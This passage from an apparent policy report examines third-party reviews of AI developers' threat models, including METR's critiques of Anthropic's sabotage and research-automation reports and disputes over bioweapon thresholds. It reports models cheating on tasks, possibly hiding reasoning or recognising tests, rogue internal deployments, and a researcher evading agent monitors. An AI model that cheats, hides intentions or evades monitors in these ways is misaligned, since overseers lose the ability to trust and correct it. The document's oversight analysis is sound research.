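OpenAI promised in 2025 to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also report possible violations of the framework, or concerns about how the company carries it out. But the framework does not require anyone to record objections that the group considered and rejected. In its governance framework, OpenAI also commits to writing down foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A record of dissent would also show who thinks those conditions already apply.

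In a hypothetical case, a reviewer objects that a threat model assumes harm can begin only after release. The author replies that the test systems are isolated. The group approves the threat model without requiring monitoring, but agrees to reconsider if a model solves a specified set of difficult hacking tasks. The record needs only a few lines, covering the objection, the reply, the decision, who made it, and the result that would reopen the question.

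After an incident, an investigator could use this entry to check whether the group had considered the danger. If nobody had thought of it, the company would need a wider range of reviewers. If somebody had raised it and been overruled, more reviewers wouldn't help much, and the company should examine who can overrule reviewers and on what evidence. Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI underestimated the model is consistent with either case.

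Such a record has drawbacks. Staff may write less frankly if they expect a journalist or a lawyer to read it, and managers may settle awkward disputes before the meeting. Some people will file objections mainly to protect themselves. A company could reduce these problems by showing the full record only to the board committee and external reviewers, and publishing a summary. Anthropic's decision to publish its Stress-Testing Team's review suggests that companies can be more open than this.

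Published criticism may have no effect. thezvi complains that at several points in the August report Anthropic concedes a version of his objections but doesn't change its conclusions. Whoever signs off on a threat model should therefore have to record what each objection changed, even if it changed nothing.

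## How METR and SecureBio reviewed developers' threat models

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk arguments since October 2025, and each time published some record of which objections Anthropic had dealt with. It agreed with all three conclusions but found fault with parts of the reasoning. By May 2026 the faults were serious enough that METR thought Anthropic's report didn't support its conclusion.

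METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue.

### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy in Claude Opus 4. The work took about ten weeks.

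METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own assessment depended on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that training had never penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. An outsider can't check these things just by using the model.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The pilot report's admission that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information seems to have come from this exchange. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but Anthropic would not have corrected it without METR's follow-up question.

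For much of the review, METR had to trust what Anthropic told it. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is thin evidence that the answers were accurate. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

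METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Recognising a test, or leaving a bad motive unmentioned, may be simple enough to do without writing anything down. If so, the model could behave well in tests for the wrong reasons without leaving a trace. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

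METR had two other objections, both to the threat model itself. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't manage the complex actions needed to sabotage safety research or poison training data, but it hadn't explained how it judged their complexity. METR pointed out that existing models might be capable of such sabotage if no precautions were in place. METR also thought Anthropic paid too little attention to "steering", in which an AI slows safety research by influencing what a team works on.

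An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic resolved more than 11 of the original issues, because some of those in the published version were new.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR received the report on 11 February and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR reviewed it again.

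METR published both reviews and recommends the review of the original version, which seems like the right default. If only the later review were public, readers couldn't tell how well the company had reasoned before outsiders corrected it. The original version is also a better guide to reports that nobody outside the company reviews.

In response to Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For one significant issue, METR had said that Anthropic should spell out which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove. The other was that Anthropic had based its argument mainly on reinforcement learning, although dangerous goals might also arise in earlier stages of training.

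METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about Claim 3, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR expected the model to be able to recognise them. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because the two setups differed. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but the fact that the assessment missed it suggests that it could have missed other things.

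Another objection was that Anthropic's 2026 report left out an assumption listed in the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The case against one of the report's eight pathways, sabotage at other AI developers, still depended on that assumption. If a competitor with weaker safeguards began using Claude for much of its research, that part of the argument would weaken, and nothing in the report would prompt anyone to revisit it.

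The report left out some of what METR learned. For example, Anthropic had published a worrying result on SHADE-Arena, the test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

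METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It relied much more heavily on this kind of evidence in its next review.

### The automated-research section, May 2026

The threat model in METR's third review is AI that speeds up research dangerously. Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
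2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

From 6 March, METR had access to an unpublished supplement. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, the questions from a staff survey and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

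Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

METR found several problems with this. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. A 40% chance would hardly justify a rating of "very low". Even if every respondent ticked that box, the survey would show only that they all thought the chance was below 50%.

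The respondents weren't unanimous at first. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, who explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, which can bias a survey even if everyone is honest.

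Suppose 4 of 16 people think a replacement is likely and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the 4 say "likely", and so do three of the 12. If the company then questions only the people who said "likely", it corrects the three wrong answers but misses the person who wrongly said "unlikely", so it reports three instead of four. It could avoid this by following up with a random sample of all 16.

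The count was also wrong. In March, METR had understood that all five changed their answers, but it later learned from the details of the follow-up that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in "none". METR suggested saying that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

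The framing may have pushed people towards reassuring answers too. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's earlier policy called for stronger safeguards, and respondents were told at the start that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

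The argument would have failed even with a perfect survey, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR's example is a model that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction takes 10% of a project's time and AI does the other 90% ten times as fast, the project takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time. It finishes about five times as fast, even though the model fails the test of full automation.

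That figure is invented and probably overstates the effect on AI progress, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic itself distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the rate of progress. But the argument does have a gap between steps 2 and 4.

Step 3 had no explicit argument behind it. METR thought AI would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in each field. A model might in principle automate some dangerous part of biology or hacking while remaining a mediocre AI researcher.

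### Why METR could reject the argument and accept the conclusion

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field.

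One judgement is about whether the evidence in the report establishes the conclusion, and the other is about whether the conclusion is true given everything METR knew by May. To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that the model can automate research. If the survey result is twice as likely when the model can't do this as when it can, their credence falls to about 5%. If months of uneventful public use are also 20 times as likely when it can't, their credence then falls to about 0.3%. Calling the risk very low would be reasonable with both kinds of evidence, but not with the survey alone.

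In its original review, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but wasn't enough by itself.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, before the months of public use, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it made the decision. A model used only internally, such as "Model 2" in Anthropic's August report, has no record of public use, so the developer's own argument has to be much stronger.

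METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. In its updated review, METR dropped those two issues but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage. It also suggested tracking indicators that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

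In August, Anthropic asked whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. This question covers acceleration short of full automation, but the answer still relied on the kind of staff judgements that METR had criticised.

### SecureBio and the weapons threat models

METR didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report and acknowledges that it lacks expertise in those fields. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' biological capabilities and safeguards, can fill part of this gap. It has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

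SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this kind of review as the minimum for every major release. An assessor gets all the non-public data behind the company's decision, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions about the risk. The assessor is reviewing the company's case, so it could do this without running any tests of its own.

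The post shows how much harder a review is with only public evidence. It examines Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. Like METR, it agrees with the conclusion but criticises the support for it. Most of the case depended on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated biology task, the post estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate what the model can do. Public evidence can't settle this because Anthropic hasn't published how the score changes with a larger budget.

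Anthropic had let outsiders test a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for risks such as autonomy, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. A company's claims about these risks are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details are often too dangerous to publish.

A specialist reviewer also needs to look beyond the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the disclosure in its headline was the most serious one in the August risk report. Tests of the model's knowledge would not have revealed it.

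### The Frontier Risk Report

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly followed the company's own threat models. METR chose the threat model itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, and applied it to the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The threat is a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that runs autonomously inside a company without human knowledge or permission.

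Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the companies' approval for which confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR assessed the companies as a whole between 16 February and 16 March, so it could include models that weren't near release.

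METR sorted the evidence into *means* (the harmful actions agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

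METR wrote "plausibly" and didn't claim that such a deployment had happened. The Hugging Face break-in two months later suggests that METR was right to assess internal models, although it began in a test that OpenAI had set up and so doesn't match METR's scenario exactly.

The report has one clear advantage over a review of a company's own document, which is that METR could begin with a danger and ask every company for the same information. METR's earlier review of Anthropic started from the eight pathways Anthropic had listed. METR lost some of that advantage because it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn about the state of the industry but can't easily tell which company most needs to improve.

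### Who chooses, pays and publishes

METR gained some editorial freedom over these four projects, though not steadily.

| METR's work | What companies could do before publication | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact the text or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
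| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Redact the text or veto publication | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold their own information, or leave the project silently | METR removed some supporting details |

Anthropic never used its veto, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. No company could block the Frontier Risk Report, but one that disliked what METR was finding could have withdrawn before approving any disclosures, and the public might never have known that it took part.

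METR is unusually frank about how its relationships with companies affect its work. It says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. A reader commented under the announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report is not flattering overall. But METR would depend on companies even without any payment, because a company that feels badly treated can refuse access next time.

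Anthropic's rules address some of this. Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and reasons to be candid. Reviewers, their superiors and their organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and reviewers and their superiors can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic still selects them, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice.

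The rules are weaker on when a review has to happen. Unless the Trust asks for one, Anthropic must get an external review only if a risk report is both significantly redacted and about a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has judged to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR's May review showed that Anthropic had poorly supported a closely related judgement. A company that underestimates its model's research ability could therefore decide that no outsider needs to check the estimate. A fixed schedule, or a trigger controlled by someone else, would avoid this.

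Reviews also tend to arrive late. Anthropic sends a risk report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that helped to write it, describes how it applies each part:

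- **Access.** It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in public.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses any funding, never lets payment depend on the results and gives developers no control over its work.
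- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the writing.
- **Transparency.** It discloses the tests, settings, results and period of access in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio indicates whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

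Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 would be hard to reconcile with these practices. METR wants to move toward similar practices, under which companies could redact secrets but not block a review.

SecureBio keeps some test tasks private and compares a model's results on them with its results on more widely used tasks. A model that does much better on the widely used tasks may have learned the answers in training. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that the company can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

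These practices mostly concern tests of a model. An evaluator could follow all of them and still test an ability that has little to do with the harm. METR's reviews of Anthropic complement them, because METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who works from documents depends on the company's description of its systems, but an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine them directly. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an early trial at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher spent weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort.

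This result is less alarming than it sounds because the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models needing to write their plans down, which METR had questioned for simpler tasks in its review of the pilot report. Defeating a monitor is presumably harder than recognising a test, so the two positions are compatible, but as models improve they may be able to do harder tasks without writing their plans down.

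In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The value of these pledges will depend on their terms. An evaluator who needs permission to access each system, or who can't publish without the company's approval, would see more than METR did in 2025 but have no more power to act on what they found.

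OpenAI's new safety reviews before internal use and before release are obvious points to involve an embedded evaluator. If a danger arises during training or testing, as one did in July, the evaluator would have to be involved earlier.

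## Public disputes over the threat models of Anthropic, xAI and Cohere

Most critics never get the access that METR had at Anthropic. They work from public documents, comparing one version of a policy with the next or a company's claims with published research. This lets them catch a change in a threshold and sometimes show that the company has described the change badly, but they can rarely establish what a model can do.

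### How Anthropic redefined CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known types of weapons and use them to cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers novel weapons and more capable groups. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so most of the argument is now about CB-2.

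Under the old wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors develop and use novel weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered moderately resourced groups, including teams backed by experts, causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It called this "an inherently uncertain threat model".

Anthropic changed the wording on 26 May. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the company considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. According to the policy, this means that a well-resourced team could do the whole job with the model. Such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a small number, perhaps hundreds, of world-leading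 specialists.

Three invented cases show the difference.

| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|
| Saves an expert-backed team a year, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist | Reached, if a year is significant | Not reached |
| Does the specialist's part, but the team can't complete another part | Probably reached | Not reached |
| Lets a team with no such specialist do the whole job | Reached | Reached |

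The new wording has some advantages over "significantly help", which is as vague as Meta's "significant uplift". Any model that is good at biology will help a team of biologists to some extent, whereas experts can at least describe what a leading specialist contributes and test whether a model can do the same. Comparing new models with those of 2023 also guards against risk creep. Anthropic now counts weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, which lowers the threshold in that respect.

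In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the main critic, thezvi, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach. He is right about the help a model has to give, but he overlooks the change in severity. He argues that the lack of a top virologist is only one of many layers of defence. He presumes that a well-funded state programme would have a chance with second-tier virologists, and he doubts that a model has to support the whole job to be dangerous.

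An example with made-up numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose a project has to get past five barriers and has a 50% chance at each, so it succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that replaces the specialist removes one barrier and doubles the chance of success to 6%. Another model replaces nobody but raises the chance at every barrier to 70%, which raises the chance of success to 17%, more than five times the original figure. The new threshold describes only the first model, even though the second adds far more risk.

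Now suppose the specialist barrier is much harder than the rest, with a 2% chance of getting past it. The project then succeeds about once in 800 attempts. Removing that barrier makes success 50 times as likely, whereas raising the chance of getting past each of the other four from 50% to 70% makes it less than four times as likely. In this case Anthropic's threshold correctly identifies the model that adds more risk.

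The dispute therefore depends on how much harder the specialist barrier is than the others, which is a factual question. Anthropic assumes an answer when its threshold calls scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier". By August, thezvi accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but still worried about considering only that one.

### A clarification or a higher bar

Anthropic wrote in its log of policy versions that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which it published two days after the change took effect, it called the new wording a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its past arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by an independent service that monitors companies' terms,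 preserves the passage.

That is probably true, but it doesn't make the change a clarification. If a company raises a threshold, every model that fell below the old one will also fall below the new one. To show that the two wordings mean the same thing, Anthropic would also have to show that no model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one.

Anthropic's later statements suggest that a model could meet the old wording of CB-2 but not the new one. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, the company acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but still concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old wording's "significantly help", so Anthropic would have struggled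 to reach the same conclusion under it.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. In May, thezvi hoped the company would say so openly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he understood that it hadn't. The August statement comes close to such an admission for Anthropic's later models.

Anthropic skipped some of its manual testing of Opus 4.8 on the grounds that Mythos Preview was more capable, even though Opus 4.8 scored higher on two of the chemical and biological tests. Relying on the older model's results is harder to justify because Anthropic had just redefined the threshold that those results are supposed to inform.

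Raising the bar for CB-2 has moderate practical stakes, since it postpones Anthropic's planned response but Anthropic could still take the same steps earlier. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those it uses for CB-1. It would also identify the most worrying routes to harm and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them. It thinks the whole industry should go further, with safeguards that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it doesn't promise to do this alone.

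thezvi doesn't oppose every relaxation of a rule, because a company that could never loosen its rules would never write strict ones. He wants companies to need much better reasons when a release is pending, and to accept some real costs even when a rule has come to look foolish. Anthropic could meet much of his objection by judging its next few models against both wordings. Readers would then see whether a model had stayed below CB-2 because of its abilities or because of the new definition.

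### The experts behind the Mythos 5.1 decision

The new threshold also relies more on expert judgement, because someone has to decide whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. This strengthens the September 2026 critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, which accepted Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the company for relying on a few experts and disclosing no third-party check.

The number of specialists matters if danger signs are easy to miss. If only one specialist in four would notice a particular dangerous ability in a model, three working independently would all miss it 42% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 6% of the time. The real figures would be higher if the specialists shared blind spots.

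The critics also said that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. They expected expert grading, which is slow, to become impractical as models improve and companies have less time to test them before release. They recommended recruiting more experts and building automated tests of the steps that hold attackers back.

Recruiting may be difficult. Anthropic says there may be only hundreds of the specialists a model would have to replace, and few of them are likely to be free at short notice. An outside review like SecureBio's of an earlier risk report might be easier to arrange, because it doesn't need a new panel of specialists for each model.

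### xAI's deleted thresholds

Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most new versions of its policy, so critics could find and dispute the change to CB-2. The dispute over xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, concerns numerical thresholds in its draft safety framework. xAI dropped them from the final version in August 2025, a month after it released its Grok 4 model.

Deleting a threshold doesn't by itself prove that a company did so because its model failed to meet it, though that is the obvious suspicion. Companies publish drafts partly to get comments, and they would stop doing so if critics treated every later change as a broken promise. A company can also have good reasons to abandon a threshold. A benchmark score may turn out to be a poor measure of whether a model could help with a real attack, or models may improve until the test no longer separates safe ones from dangerous ones.

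To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know the limit in the draft, Grok 4's score on the same test under the same conditions, and xAI's reason for the change. A company's objection to a test is more credible if the company raises it before knowing the score, and more credible still if the company replaces the test with a better one.

xAI isn't the only company to raise this problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment unless the company keeps a log of changes and gives its reasons. They also argue that explicit limits make any weakening visible. That puts a company that publishes numbers in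 an uncomfortable position, because people will notice when it removes them. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can relax its standards without editing a word.

thezvi has become pessimistic about thresholds in general. If a leading developer's model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed any threshold. If he is right, a published threshold mostly shows what a company was worried about when it wrote the document, and readers should pay more attention to the reasons it gives for each decision.

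### Cohere's missing risk

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models mainly to businesses, excluded autonomy risks (the dangers of AI systems acting without human direction) from its framework. One of its reasons was that studies of these risks lacked clear threat models.

This argument has some merit, because a company can't design a useful test for a harm that nobody has described, and a policy full of vague dangers may distract staff from fraud and data leaks that are already hurting customers. OpenAI applies a similar rule, but it keeps working on threat models for some of the dangers it excludes. If a company excludes a danger for lack of a threat model and does no such work, nobody is responsible for writing one.

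The argument has also become weaker since 2025. Anthropic has divided sabotage by AI into eight pathways, METR has assessed the risk of rogue deployments at four companies, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test. The scenarios are now clear, though people can still dispute how likely such events are to become catastrophic. Cohere could still argue that its models aren't capable enough to cause such harm, or that its customers use them in settings too limited for it. Either would be a better reason than the absence of a threat model, because tests and customer records could support or refute it.

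### Early doubts about biological risk

Cohere staff also helped apply this standard to biology. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the threat models were sound and whether researchers had good ways to test them. The paper first circulated in 2024, and three of its thirteen authors, including the lead author, worked at Cohere.

The paper examined two threat models. In the first, a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning, and the paper found four studies of this. One involved 9 to 12 students and did not compare using a model with using the internet alone. A study by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants, and one by OpenAI with 100, found no statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models but did not give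 enough detail to show whether the result was significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

In the second threat model, attackers use specialised AI tools that work with biological data. Peppin and colleagues found no known case of anyone using such a tool to cause real harm. The tools were often unreliable outside simulations, and using them well took expertise and resources that few attackers would have.

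Peppin and colleagues' most important objection was that both threat models stopped too early. Finding information is usually one of the first stages of an attack, and later stages require materials, equipment and practical skill. They knew of no experiment linking a language model's help in finding information to success at those later stages. They asked for "whole-chain" analysis, which is close to the traceability requirement for a company's own documents.

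They concluded that the evidence didn't support popular concerns about the models of the time, but wrote that dismissing the possibility of future harm "would be irresponsible". The reassuring evidence was also thin. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so several statistically non-significant results don't prove that the models made no difference.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the sceptics in September 2025 with *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It said that every safety framework leading AI developers had published by July of that year mentioned biological risk. Its two main reasons for concern were that a virus could spread far beyond its first victims and that advances in biotechnology had made some of the necessary materials easier to obtain. The company described the danger as unlikely but high-impact, and acknowledged that its own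 staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

Anthropic also had new evidence. In several controlled trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, got much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical errors. This is a clear change from the earlier studies, but the trials tested only written plans, and Anthropic concedes that such trials are imperfect proxies for real attacks.

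The company had tried to go further in 2024 with a small laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, so the company thought tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of an obstacle than many sceptics believed. The pilot could hardly have shown a benefit from Claude, because it had only eight participants and the tasks were easy enough that people without AI had little room to improve.

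### The laboratory trial of 2026

A much larger trial, published in February 2026, tested 153 novices on harder laboratory work. Of the 77 who had AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

The difference of one person means very little. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the success rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without it to almost three times that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group. The trial is strong evidence against larger effects. If AI had allowed half of the novices to finish, the researchers would have seen it.

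The result supports Peppin and colleagues' main point. Claude models from mid-2025 helped people write much better plans, but novices with AI models from the same period were no more likely to finish the work in a laboratory than novices without them. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and participants, but it suggests that a developer can't treat better plans as proof that a person has become more dangerous. The low success rate in both groups also makes Anthropic's remark about tacit knowledge look premature for anything beyond basic procedures.

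The trial has two limits that matter for the dispute over CB-2. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Its participants were also novices, so the result bears mainly on CB-1. The team that Anthropic describes in CB-2 has recent PhDs who already know how to work in a laboratory. If a lack of practical skill stopped the novices, such a team might gain much more from the same advice, but the trial didn't test this.

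The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence that a model does increase the risk before policymakers made rules based on that risk. A trial whose result is compatible with both a large fall and a near tripling neither rules out an increase in risk nor demonstrates one, so each side can keep its position. Precaution seems the better default when the possible harm is a pandemic and the main drawback is a filter that blocks a narrow class of biological information. But a company that relies on precaution should state in its threat model what result would persuade it to remove the filter.

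## How SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate companies' risk modelling

Critics such as thezvi usually examine one company at a time, so it is hard to tell whether a gap they find is unusual. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, each compare many companies against a single list of criteria. SaferAI scores the text of safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an expert panel to grade companies' broader conduct. Both assessments cover threat models, which SaferAI calls risk models.

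### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The team calls the criteria an aspirational benchmark and expected low scores because those industries have had decades of practice.

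Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention a practice, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if nothing could be better. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, more than 100,000 words, so a company that disputes a score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread.

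This checking doesn't show how far two people would have differed if they had scored the frameworks separately, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. In the KU Leuven study of STRIDE, the two experts marked separately, so the study could report how often they disagreed.

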